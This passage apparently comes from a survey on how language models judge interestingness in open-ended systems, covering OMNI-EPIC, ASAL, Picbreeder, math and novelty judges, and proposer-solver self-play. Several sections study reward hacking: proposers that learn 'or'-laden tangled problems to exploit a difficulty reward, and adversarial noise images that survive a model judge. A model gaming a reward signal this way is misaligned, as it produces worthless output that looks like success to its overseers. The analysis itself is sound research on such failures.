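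A system optimises against a judge when it changes its outputs, or whatever produces them, to get higher scores. A judge can also be used only to filter outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator writes 1,000 tasks, of which 200 are worthwhile. If the judge passes 90% of the worthwhile tasks and 5% of the worthless ones, 180 worthwhile tasks and 40 worthless ones get through. Despite its errors, the judge has raised the share of worthwhile tasks from 20% to 82%.

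If the generator is rewarded whenever the judge passes a task, each of the 40 bad tasks receives the same reward as each of the 180 good ones, so training makes both kinds more common. If bad tasks that pass are easier to write than good ones, training can favour them until the judge passes nearly everything, while the share of worthwhile tasks may fall below the original 20%. This can happen despite the judge's 5% error rate because that rate was measured on the untrained generator's tasks, and training changes which worthless tasks the judge sees.

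Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law and expect any model of interestingness to show pathologies once a system optimises against it. They give the example of fine-tuning a task generator to produce tasks the judge rates as interesting, which might eventually make the judge a poor indicator of interestingness. They suggest updating the judge with human feedback. OMNI's results don't test this forecast, because the system did not optimise against its model of interestingness.

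A system that breeds new outputs from those a judge prefers is optimising against that judge, even if no neural network's weights change. A filter can also have lasting effects if the system uses the outputs that passed as examples for generating new ones.

### Environments written in code

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) extended the method so that a language model writes the training environments as well as choosing the tasks. EPIC stands for "Environments Programmed in Code". In principle, such a system could create any task that a computer can simulate. The version they built used one physics simulator and a wheeled robot that could drive, turn and jump.

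Each round begins with a group of similar tasks from an archive, including some that earlier agents failed. A language model reads them and describes a new task that should be learnable and interesting. A model then writes the environment in Python, with the objects, the reward and a test for success, and gets up to five attempts to fix code that doesn't run. A model of interestingness compares the task with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly new. Otherwise, an agent trains on it, starting from the skills of an agent that solved a similar task. If training fails, the system can revise the environment and try again. Tasks that the agent learns and tasks that it keeps failing both enter the archive.

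This judge is also a filter, but its decisions have lasting effects because a dull task that it passes enters the archive and can become an example for later tasks. In the training run that Faldor and colleagues illustrate, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge discarded only one. Interest probably influenced that run mostly through the generator's prompt, which asked for interesting tasks.

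Faldor and colleagues tested the contribution of interest by removing both the request and the filter, so the test can't separate their effects. The full system produced significantly more varied tasks. It also did better on a measure of progress that counts new tasks if they are neither too easy nor too hard, the system eventually solves them, and a language model judges them interesting. The last condition makes the comparison partly circular, because the full system already selects for tasks that a language model judges interesting. Variety is a form of novelty, so it doesn't show that the extra tasks were worth learning either. Fifty people checked some of the system's judgements and agreed with 72.7% of them, but those judgements were about whether a robot had succeeded, not whether the tasks were interesting.

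One of the published tasks has an attractive description that its code only partly implements. The robot is supposed to clean up a construction site by carrying bricks, metal and planks one at a time to the right bins, while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator with a swinging arm. In the code, the bulldozer is a moving box and the excavator is a sphere travelling in a circle. The robot picks up a piece of debris by touching it, and the piece counts as delivered if it later touches the correct bin. The code doesn't enforce the limit of one piece at a time. The task comes from a longer run in which Faldor and colleagues skipped the training and assumed that every task would succeed, so no agent had to attempt it.

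They also made a version in which people play the generated tasks as game levels adjusted to their skill. A task meant to teach a robot can thus become entertainment with few changes.

Later systems have applied the same filter to tests for language models. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one model generates families of tasks to explore what a model can do, and GPT-4o judges whether each new family is "interestingly new" compared with its closest neighbours. GPT-4o is the judge whichever model writes the tasks, so that the results are comparable. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses a similar yes-or-no check against the three closest tasks in its archive. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, notes that language models now often make such judgements, although nobody knows whether these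 judgements match what people value.

### Searching for artificial life

Researchers in artificial life study simulations in which simple rules produce lifelike behaviour. They have mostly found good rules by trial and error. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) automated the search with CLIP, a neural network trained on images and text from the internet. CLIP turns each image or phrase into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings.

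Their system, ASAL, optimises directly against CLIP. In one mode, a person types a phrase such as "a caterpillar" and the search adjusts the simulation until CLIP finds a close match. Another mode looks for simulations that keep changing. If $z_T$ is CLIP's description of the picture at time $T$, the search chooses the simulation's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_T\left[\max_{T'<T}\,\langle z_T, z_{T'}\rangle\right].$$

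The angle brackets denote similarity. For each picture, the formula finds the most similar earlier picture, and a simulation scores well if even this closest match is not very similar. This is close to novelty search, with CLIP replacing the hand-made distance measure. Kumar and colleagues rely on CLIP to detect the differences that a person would notice, but never use it to rate how interesting something is.

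Kumar and colleagues applied this mode to all 262,144 rules in a family of grid simulations that includes Conway's Game of Life, a famous example of complex behaviour from simple rules. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%. This is a reasonable check on the measure, although up to about 13,000 other rules could have scored higher. In a separate search for varied simulations, they thought the results looked better with CLIP than with a comparison of raw pixels.

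The simulations probably limited how badly the search could go wrong. Kumar and colleagues left their most flexible family of simulations out of the search for lasting novelty because they suspected it would not produce meaningful structure. If a simulation could set every pixel freely, it could score well by showing a series of unrelated pictures. Fixed rules prevent this, much as walls kept the robots in novelty search from wandering into empty space.

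*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) replaces the person who writes the target phrases with Gemma-3, a small model that can process text and video. Given video of the current simulation, Gemma-3 proposes a different target that should lead to "interesting lifelike behaviour". The search then adjusts the simulation to raise CLIP's score for how well it matches that target. Gemma-3's judgement of what is interesting therefore determines the targets, but the search does not optimise against that judgement directly, only against CLIP's score.

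The gains were small. When the search pursued only the latest target, novelty within a simulation rose by an average of 0.009 over eight rounds, from scores of around 0.05. The rise was indistinguishable from zero, at 0.002, when the search pursued all the targets so far. Gemma-3's suggestions also covered a narrow range. After a run that began with a pepperoni pizza, it suggested "pulsating bioluminescence", and in a run that began with a flower it proposed "fragment" four times in a row. Baid and colleagues suspect that Gemma-3 learned to associate such simulations with biology from its training data.

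### Breeding pictures for a model

The best evidence on what happens when selection follows a model's preferences comes from a copy of Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from about 2008 to 2016. A visitor chose a favourite from a set of abstract images, the site produced mutated versions of it, and the visitor chose again. Anyone could continue from a published picture, and over time users found recognisable faces, insects and cars.

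*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) gave the users' role to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model started from a published picture or a random set, chose parents from 15 images at a time, and published one picture after 20 generations. Fresh copies of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5, and the highest-rated ones were among those offered to later sessions. Selection therefore optimises the pictures to suit Gemini's choices, without changing the model's weights.

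After 2,000 sessions, Earle and colleagues measured how much the pictures in each archive varied in appearance and how much the captions Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for them varied in meaning. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Who selected the pictures | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini, one set of instructions | 0.614 | 0.696 |
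| Gemini, 1,000 invented personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With one set of instructions, Gemini's archive was hardly more varied than one produced by random selection, although it contained more recognisable objects. It held dozens of trivial variations on the same shapes, such as foxes and fishbones. When Earle and colleagues gave the model its last ten steps, several runs filled with almost photographic soda cans viewed from above. Random choices during breeding made the pictures more varied but less sharp, and the model still kept returning to the same few ancestors, which Earle and colleagues call "stubborn favoritism".

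Giving the model 1,000 different personalities raised both scores, and the variety of meaning slightly exceeded that of the human archive. But 10–20% of the pictures were busy, mostly grey patterns that no person could interpret. These patterns were almost absent under other settings. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, which are inputs that exploit a network's errors. A pattern might survive because the model, under each personality, interprets it to fit that personality's interests.

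They have not yet tested that explanation. If it is right, it also casts doubt on the scores, because the same model selected the patterns and wrote the captions, and it may have described noise as if it showed many different things. Selection alone would then have produced what Zhang and colleagues forecast. A newer judge, Gemini 3 Pro, concentrated more on perfecting a few forms and did worse than its predecessor. Two smaller Qwen models filled their archives with noise.

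## How closely models' sense of interest matches people's

A language model can stand in for people's sense of interest only if its judgements match theirs. Researchers have checked this for mathematics problems, theorems and research ideas. Models' judgements often match people's average judgement well for things that people wrote, but less well for things that machines wrote, which are mostly what an open-ended system has to judge.

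### Ratings of mathematics problems

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 crowd workers with college experience of mathematics to rate ten problems each from a set of 18. Eight of the 18 came from American school competitions, eight were altered versions of these, for example with larger numbers or an extra step, and two were controls, one of them the sum 28 + 13. The workers thought about each problem for at least a minute, then rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems, usually 20 times each.

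Mishra and colleagues compared average ratings using $R^2$, the share of the variation in one set of ratings that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. $R^2$ between a model and people ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 and was highest for models from the company Mistral. When they split the people at random into two groups, $R^2$ between the groups' averages was 0.72. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as one group of people predicted the other's.

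A model can score above 0.72 without judging better than people do, because each model had to predict the average of everyone, which is less noisy than the average of half the group. With only 18 problems, the 0.72 is also uncertain (95% interval 0.53 to 0.87). The problems include a sum that nearly everyone finds dull, which makes it easier for any judge to agree with people.

The models separated interest from difficulty much less than people did. Within one person's ratings, the $R^2$ between interest and difficulty averaged 0.47. For reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, it was about 0.9 or higher, reaching 0.96 for OpenAI's o3. Some of the gap may be noise, because each person rated a problem only once, while repeated ratings smooth out a model's fluctuations. Still, if a judge treats interest as nearly the same thing as difficulty, a generator could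 easily satisfy it by adding steps to a dull problem or enlarging its numbers.

Averages can also agree when the individual ratings don't. If half of a group rates a problem 20 and the other half rates it 80, a model that always answers 50 matches the group's average exactly, but every rating would have to move 30 points to turn one set into the other. This average movement is called the Wasserstein distance. It was 9.5 points between two random halves of the crowd workers. Mistral 7B, a small model, came closest to people at 12.4 points, and the other eleven models were 15.6 to 21.9 points away.

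Pooling several models' ratings reproduced the spread of people's ratings better. Mishra and colleagues tried every combination of two or more models, and the best, three Mistral models and o3, was 9.07 points from people. Choosing the best of about 4,000 combinations makes the match look closer than it is, but the distance was still only 9.13 when they chose the pool using some problems and tested it on others. Adding more models tended to make the match worse. A pool of GPT-5 and o3, whose ratings were very similar, was still 20.6 points from people.

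A pool of model answers can vary as much as people's answers do, but for different reasons. Mistral 7B was close to people only when its answers were sampled with more randomness. With less randomness, its distance from people rose from 12.4 to 19.0, so some of its apparent variety of opinion may be noise.

Mishra and colleagues asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad to rate how much various factors matter to making a problem interesting. The contestants' answers on each factor covered the whole scale from "not important" to "very important", whereas most models gave only one or two different answers in 50 attempts. When the contestants judged actual Olympiad problems, the reasons they chose most often were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution, so a judge that rates problems by difficulty would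 miss much of what interested them.

The last test used problems written by three of the models. The researchers discarded the invalid ones by hand, and 30 new participants rated a selection of the rest without knowing where the problems came from. The average ratings for the three models were 59, 62 and 63, with no significant difference. Models can therefore write problems that people find fairly interesting.

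The models were worse at judging the machine-written problems. The best judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.336 with people's, an $R^2$ of about 0.11, which was not significantly different from zero. Models that had agreed more with people about human-written problems showed no sign of agreeing more than other models about these. Part of the drop may come from the narrower range of problems, since all were meant to be interesting and none was as dull as 28 + 13. But the problems also differed in kind. On a map that places texts with similar meanings together, human-written and machine-written problems mostly formed separate clusters.

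### Theorems that mathematicians single out

Gangloff inferred interest from choices that mathematicians make in their ordinary work, rather than by asking people for ratings. The main source was Mathlib, a mathematics library for the proof checker Lean with 237,115 hand-written theorems. Its contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, link to some from lists of famous or commonly taught theorems, and refer to some by name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

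Gangloff described each theorem by features that are available as soon as someone has proved it. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results below the theorem, and how surprising the statement is to a language model. Each feature is a percentile within the theorem's subfield. The interest of a theorem $x$ to a group $c$ is a weighted sum of the features, and a higher sum makes the group more likely to single the theorem out:

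$$I_c(x) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\varphi_k(x), \qquad \Pr[y_c(x)=1] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_c+I_c(x))}}.$$

Here $\varphi_k(x)$ is the theorem's percentile on feature $k$, and $w_{c,k}$ is how much that feature affects the group's choices. The label $y_c(x)$ is 1 if the group singled out the theorem, and $b_c$ reflects how often the group singles out theorems in general. Fitting the model to the labels gives the weights.

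The measure of success, AUROC, is here the probability that a theorem the group singled out scores higher than one in the same subfield that the group didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The language-model judge, Qwen2.5-32B, read each theorem's statement and rated from 0 to 9 how significant mathematicians would consider it.

| Predictor | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
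|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features did slightly better than the judge on main results, but the comparison is uneven because the model using the features was trained on the mathematicians' choices, while the judge had no such training and was given no proofs. When Gangloff also gave it the proofs, the judge matched the features on main results and named theorems and did better on the lists. Its advantage on the lists seems to come from information about which results people teach and survey. The judge also did better than the features in ordinary research papers, where most of a proof's dependencies are implicit. In Mathlib, combining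 the features and the judge worked best, so each provided information that the other lacked.

Gangloff also measured how much of this taste the groups share, by fitting one set of weights $w_0$ to all three groups at once. A group's share is the part of its above-chance accuracy that survives when the shared weights replace its own:

$$s_c = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_c(w_0) - \tfrac12}{\mathrm{AUROC}_c(w_c) - \tfrac12}.$$

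For main results this is $(0.758 - 0.5)/(0.783 - 0.5)$, or 91%. It is 98% for named theorems and 99% for the lists. The shared weights give higher scores to new results whose proofs are long relative to the statement and draw on a deep chain of results from several subfields. Weights fitted to one subfield alone predicted its choices no better than weights fitted to all of them, so the fits showed no difference in taste between subfields.

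Individual authors differed in taste, but allowing for this raised the AUROC by only 0.008. Gangloff took about 500 prolific authors, recorded which results they mentioned in their introductions, and estimated how each author's weights differed from the common weights, separately for each half of their papers. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field.

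This agreement contrasts with the wide spread of ratings that Mishra and colleagues found, probably because of who is judging. Mathlib's labels come from groups of trained mathematicians who review one another's work, so many individual differences cancel out. The agreement also has limits within mathematics. Mathlib's shared weights predicted the famous theorems in another library, Metamath, almost as well as weights fitted to that library (0.769 against 0.778). For Metamath results whose names don't honour a person, such as "commutative law", the shared weights did worse than guessing (0.416). Groups can also single out a theorem because it is easy to teach or has a well-known author, and Gangloff acknowledges that the labels can't separate such motives from interest.

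A system that explores mathematics will often have to choose between slightly different versions of one theorem. To test how well this choice can be made, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out. The variants were special cases, weaker statements, generalisations or trivial changes, and an automatic prover confirmed that each was true. With the trivial changes left out, the features ranked the original theorem first in 62% of cases, compared with 45% for the judge and 26% for guessing.

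Most of this success came from one kind of feature, which measured how surprising a statement is given the text before it in its file. People write that text to lead up to the theorem they have chosen, so it hints at which theorem is real. Without this hindsight, and with the trivial changes included again, the features ranked the real theorem first in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for guessing and 34% for the judge.

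Even the remaining gain was misleading. When Gangloff fitted the weights without special cases and then tested them on special cases, they ranked the real theorem higher in only 16% of pairs. The weights reflected how the language model builds its variants rather than what makes the original worth keeping.

### Verdicts on research ideas

Systems that propose research often use a language model to judge which ideas are new. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, tested six models in this role. It drew 154 ideas from highly rated papers that a machine-learning conference had accepted and reviewers had praised as original, and 145 from poorly rated, rejected papers whose originality reviewers had disputed. The study relied on reviewers' comments because acceptance is a poor guide to novelty,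 since a paper can be accepted for other strengths, as Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* points out.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas, giving it only a research area, and assumed these were less novel than the praised human ideas. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs without knowing which idea was human. The sample included 25 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest judge, had got wrong, and the professor chose the human idea every time.

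The table shows how often two of the judges picked the more novel idea in each pair under different prompts. A tie counts as half a success, so guessing would give 50%.

| What the prompt asks | GPT-5.4, human pairs | GPT-5.4, human against AI | Claude Opus 4.6, human pairs | Claude Opus 4.6, human against AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more novel, given detailed criteria? | 85.4% | 80.5% | 82.8% | 88.0% |
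| Which did reviewers judge novel? | 85.4% | 94.8% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Which is novel? | 78.2% | 45.8% | 75.6% | 86.0% |
| Which did reviewers judge more novel? | 81.2% | 62.7% | 81.5% | 86.7% |

When the prompt no longer mentioned reviewers and just asked which idea was novel, GPT-5.4 went from nearly always right to slightly worse than guessing. If ties count as failures, its accuracy fell by 52.6 points, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. This instability doesn't depend on the labels being right, because contradictory verdicts on the same pair can't both be correct.

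The reference to reviewers may have led the judge to look for whichever idea resembled a real conference paper, which is a different question. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in a common format to remove differences of style, and the large shifts remained, but the content of an idea could still have revealed its origin.

The usual remedies helped little. Lowering the judges' reasoning effort reduced their scores by at most 7 points and usually made no clear difference. Supplying related papers helped some judges and misled others. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but dismissed it after reading separate papers about each concept. A newer model with unlimited web search did no better than older judges given five abstracts, and two purpose-built novelty checkers did worse than a simple prompt.

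Unstable judges also make it hard to tell whether one idea generator is better than another. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared a stronger and a weaker model from the same family, changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. The stronger model's win rate moved by up to 29 percentage points.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found a more direct conflict between models and people. They gave models the background to published computer science papers and compared the research questions the models wrote with the papers' own. Language-model judges preferred the models' questions, while experts preferred the papers'. The scoring favoured the models because it compared the best of five generated questions with a single human one. But the experts also found many of the generated questions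 too narrow or too closely tied to one source, which the judges often missed unless prompted to check for it.

Models' reluctance to criticise may contribute. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports that models tend to avoid calling any idea "not novel" and look for some new aspect even where there is none. In one large experiment, however, human experts also rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than those of other experts.

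### What average agreement hides

A small average error can still be serious when a system searches for high scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge's scores exactly match people's on 9,900 of 10,000 problems, but it gives its highest scores to the other 100, which people find worthless. A test on 18 random problems has an 83% chance ($0.99^{18}$) of including none of the worthless ones and so showing perfect agreement. But a system that keeps the 100 highest-scoring problems will keep only worthless ones.

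Ordinary noise has a milder effect. If the judge's ratings and people's ratings both follow a bell curve and have correlation $r$, a problem that the judge scores $s$ standard deviations above average will, on average, be $rs$ standard deviations above average for people. With the best agreement that Mishra and colleagues found on human-written problems ($r \approx 0.88$), people would rate a problem with $s = 3$, roughly the best of 740, about 2.6 standard deviations above average. With the best agreement they found on machine-written problems ($r \approx 0.34$), that falls to about 1. This calculation assumes that the relationship stays the same at high scores, but training a generator against the judge rewards it for finding problems where that assumption fails.

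Sternlicht and colleagues found a weakness of this sort that tests on human work would have missed. Their detailed prompt included warnings to judges, such as not to give credit for haphazard combinations of known methods. Deleting the warnings changed accuracy by at most about 3 points when both ideas in a pair came from people, but lowered every judge's accuracy by 5 to 13 points when one came from a model. The researchers suggest that models' ideas are more likely to be such combinations. A designer who tested the judge only on human ideas could have removed the warnings as unnecessary.

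Gangloff's features have weaknesses that are easier to foresee. The weights reward short statements with long proofs, and some routine calculations fit that description. Proof length is a good sign that a theorem is interesting among those people chose to write down, but an agent rewarded with these weights could look for tedious calculations.

### Evolving a measure of interest

Unlike most of these studies, *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that included a search for outputs the judge would score highly. It introduces FERMAT, a software environment in which an agent starts with a few mathematical definitions and applies rules that produce new definitions and conjectures. An automatic prover tries to settle the conjectures. A short program scores how interesting each concept is, and the agent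 uses the scores to decide what to build on.

Their method, EvoAbstract, evolves these scoring programs. A language model writes variations on the best programs so far, and every eight rounds it extracts useful code for later programs to reuse. A program's success depends on how many entries from a fixed list the agent rediscovers in 60 seconds. For number theory, the list contained 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a textbook.

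Starting from basic arithmetic, an agent that chose at random found 4.4 entries on average. An agent using the best hand-written measure, which favours concepts built in few steps, found 8.6. Tsoukalas and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write 64 measures without evolution, which averaged 6.5. These measures tended to overrate early concepts that were irrelevant to the list, and the agent built on those concepts. The best programs from EvoAbstract averaged 24.0.

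The smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote the evolved programs, so the gain came mainly from testing programs by their results. Reusing code added little. The same evolution without code reuse found 22.4 entries, a difference well within the variation between runs, and did slightly better from the other two starting points.

An agent gets no credit for a valuable concept that isn't on the textbook list, so evolution favours scoring programs that lead agents to the textbook's concepts. Even the best programs scored the concept "equals" too highly. It is useful at the start, but agents kept building on it and produced too many redundant or empty statements. The only penalty for these was lost time, so a scoring program could rank first even when much of what its agent produced was worthless.

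## Rewards for systems that write their own training problems

Many systems train a language model on problems it writes itself and reward it for writing good ones. The reward is an interest signal, and training changes the model so that its problems score higher. OMNI only used interest to filter tasks, so these systems are a better test of what an interest signal favours when a model is repeatedly trained to score higher on it.

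### The proposer-solver loop

The proposer writes problems and the solver learns by attempting them. They can be two models, or one model with two sets of instructions. One round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of problems, sometimes after reading earlier problems or a theorem that the solver should eventually prove.
2. The solver attempts each problem several times, often eight.
3. A verifier marks each attempt right or wrong. For code this can be a Python interpreter, and for formal mathematics the proof checker Lean.
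4. Training makes the solver more likely to produce answers like its correct ones, and the proposer more likely to write problems like those that earned a high reward.

The verifier checks whether an answer is correct, but it can't tell whether the problem was worth solving, so the proposer needs a reward of its own. The usual one depends on the solve rate $s$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

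$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A solver has nothing left to learn from a problem it always solves. If it always fails, it has no correct answer to learn from, and the problem may be impossible. Between these extremes, the reward is higher for harder problems. With eight attempts, the highest possible reward is 0.875, for a problem that the solver gets right once.

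In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version for arithmetic and algebra. They had no verifier for these subjects, so they treated the solver's most common answer as correct. The proposer earned 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers agreed, and 0 otherwise. Starting from a prompt that named only the topic, a small model raised its accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 79% to 95%.

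### From regret to solve rates

An earlier version of the loop, for robot arms, rewarded the proposer whenever the solver failed. On its own, that rule favours impossible tasks. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids this by rewarding regret, the gap between the best achievable score in an environment and the learner's score. Because the best achievable score is usually unknown, PAIRED trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' scores. If a maze has no way out, both agents score zero, so the program that designed the maze earns nothing. The program earns the most from mazes that the second agent can solve but the learner can't.

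Absolute Zero (2025) applies the loop to language models without any human-written problems. One model writes and solves tasks about short Python programs, such as predicting a program's output, and the system checks the answers by running the programs. Its difficulty reward is the formula above. R-Zero (2025) trains a separate proposer and solver on mathematics. It uses majority votes instead of a verifier and gives the highest reward to problems the solver gets right about half the time.

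R-Zero's gains may not last. In *D²Evo*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reran it for three rounds on a model with 8 billion parameters. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 47.2% to 51.9% in the first round, then slipped to 51.3% and 50.4%. They attribute the decline to the lack of real problems to imitate, which they say narrowed the range of questions. With their own method, which shows the proposer real problems of medium difficulty, the average rose in every round, to 55.3%. Their method also trained the solver on those real problems and used a stronger model to check the answers to invented ones, so the examples shown to the proposer may explain only part of the difference.

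### Equal difficulty, unequal value

Suppose the solver is trying to prove that $a^2+b^2+c^2 \ge ab+bc+ca$ for all real numbers, and the proposer offers two practice problems.

- **A fruitful lemma:** for all real $x$ and $y$, $x^2+y^2 \ge 2xy$.
- **A pointless tangle:** for every real $x$, either $x^4+x^2+1=0$ and $x>5$, or $x^3=7x-2$ and $x<-3$, or $x^2-x+1>0$.

Applying the lemma to each pair of $a$, $b$ and $c$ and adding the results proves the target. The tangle is true because its last clause always holds, but it doesn't help prove the target. If a weak solver proves the lemma and the tangle in one of eight attempts each, both earn a reward of $1 - \tfrac18 = 0.875$. A formula that gives the highest reward at a different solve rate would change both rewards by the same amount, so it couldn't distinguish between them either.

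Tangles are also easier to produce. Adding another "or" clause to a true statement never makes it false, but it gives the solver one more way to go wrong. A proposer can therefore make a simple fact harder to prove without making it impossible. To write the lemma, by contrast, it has to find a statement that helps with the target.

### Conclusions full of "or"

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that a proposer does learn to write tangled problems if training lasts long enough. The paper's system, Self-Guided Self-Play, tries to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean. For each theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related problem. The difficulty reward is again one minus the solve rate, with nothing for problems that the solver never proves or for the easiest 30% of the batch.

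A third model, called the Guide, judges the quality of each problem. It rates relevance to the unproved theorem ($R$, from 0 to 5), the complexity of the conclusion ($C$, from 0 to 4) and whether any assumptions are redundant ($D$, 0 or 1). Its score is

$$R + (2 - C) + (1 - D),$$

or zero if $C$ is 3 or 4. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward, rescaled within each batch. The lemma above could get the maximum score of $5+2+1=8$ and a reward of $0.875 \times 8 = 7$ before rescaling. The tangle has several unrelated clauses, so it would get zero.

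When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the proposer's problems got worse after about four million generated outputs. More than 80% of their conclusions came to contain "or", compared with less than 10% in the target theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. The proposer also produced far more problems that the solver could train on, but the solver proved fewer of the target theorems. With the Guide, conclusions stayed close to those of the targets in length and in how often they contained "or".

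The damage was modest. Curves fitted to the results predicted that the system would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and such predictions varied by about 1.1 points depending on which data were fitted. Even without the Guide, the system did substantially better than one trained on the target theorems alone. The tangles seem to have wasted computing time rather than made the solver worse.

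Another variant removed both the Guide and the target theorems. Its prompt asked for a theorem that was "interesting and mathematically meaningful", but the reward measured only difficulty. The proposer wrote many difficult problems, but the solver proved no more targets than it did without any invented problems, so the prompt's wording was evidently not enough to make the problems useful.

Leaving the proposer untrained did not work either. The solver soon mastered the kind of problem the proposer wrote and ran out of new material, and the system did worse than one with a trained proposer and no Guide. Some optimisation pressure on the proposer was therefore useful, even though it led to tangled problems.

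A difficulty reward also needs a solver whose answers vary. When Bailey and colleagues used a training method that made the solver nearly deterministic, it solved most problems either every time or never. Almost none of the proposer's problems could earn a reward, so the proposer stopped learning.

### Measuring what a problem teaches

A more direct approach is to train on a problem and see whether the solver improves. SOAR, which Shobhita Sundaram and colleagues introduced in 2026, does this with a copy of the solver. It trains the copy on a group of new problems, tests it on a separate set of reference problems and then discards the changes. The reward is the gain in accuracy:

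$$R = \mathrm{Acc}(\theta') - \mathrm{Acc}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the solver's parameters and $\theta'$ for the copy's parameters after training. This is learning progress, measured on problems that the designer cares about. A group of tangles should earn little, however hard they are.

The method takes a lot of compute, and its reward is coarse. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reimplementation that needed 16 training runs for every update of the proposer. Each run used a group of 64 problems, and all 64 received the same reward, so a good lemma in a poor group earned no more than the convoluted problems in that group.

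CompassPlay, the method that paper introduces, instead estimates the value of each problem separately without training on it. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)$ be the solver's loss, a measure of its error, on the reference problems. Let $g$ be the gradient of its loss on a new problem with a verified solution. The gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, so one step of training moves a small distance $\eta$ the opposite way, to $\theta - \eta g$. The value of the new problem is how much this step would reduce the loss on the reference problems:

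$$U = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g).$$

Over a small enough step, the loss changes almost in a straight line. With $g_{\text{ref}}$ as the gradient of the reference loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle + O(\eta^2),$$

where $\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$ is the inner product of the two gradients and $O(\eta^2)$ is an error that shrinks with the square of the step. Substituting this into the definition of $U$ gives

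$$U \approx \eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle.$$

To a first approximation, a problem is therefore valuable if learning it pushes the parameters in the same direction as learning the reference problems would.

The inner product also grows with the length of the gradient. Suppose the solver has only two parameters and $g_{\text{ref}} = (1,0)$. A problem with gradient $(1,0)$ points exactly the right way and has an inner product of 1. A problem with gradient $(3,4)$ has an inner product of 3, although most of its push is in an irrelevant direction. CompassPlay therefore rewards the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

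$$r_{\cos} = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

This gives the two problems values of 1 and 0.6. With one run of each, the cosine scored 2.3 points higher than the inner product on coding tests and 3.0 points higher on mathematics.

Because the cosine measures only direction, the reward no longer estimates how much the solver would gain. The derivation also covers a single small step, so a problem that helps only after the solver has learned several other things may receive almost no reward.

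In the main coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote and solved tasks about Python programs, as in Absolute Zero. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. The table gives average accuracy over the last quarter of training. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.

| Proposer's reward | Coding tests | Mathematics tests | GPU-hours per run |
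|---|---|---|---|
| None; only the solver's objective | 55.0% | 48.0% | 70 |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9% | 47.7% | 71 |
| Gradient alignment (CompassPlay) | 58.4% | 50.4% | 95 |

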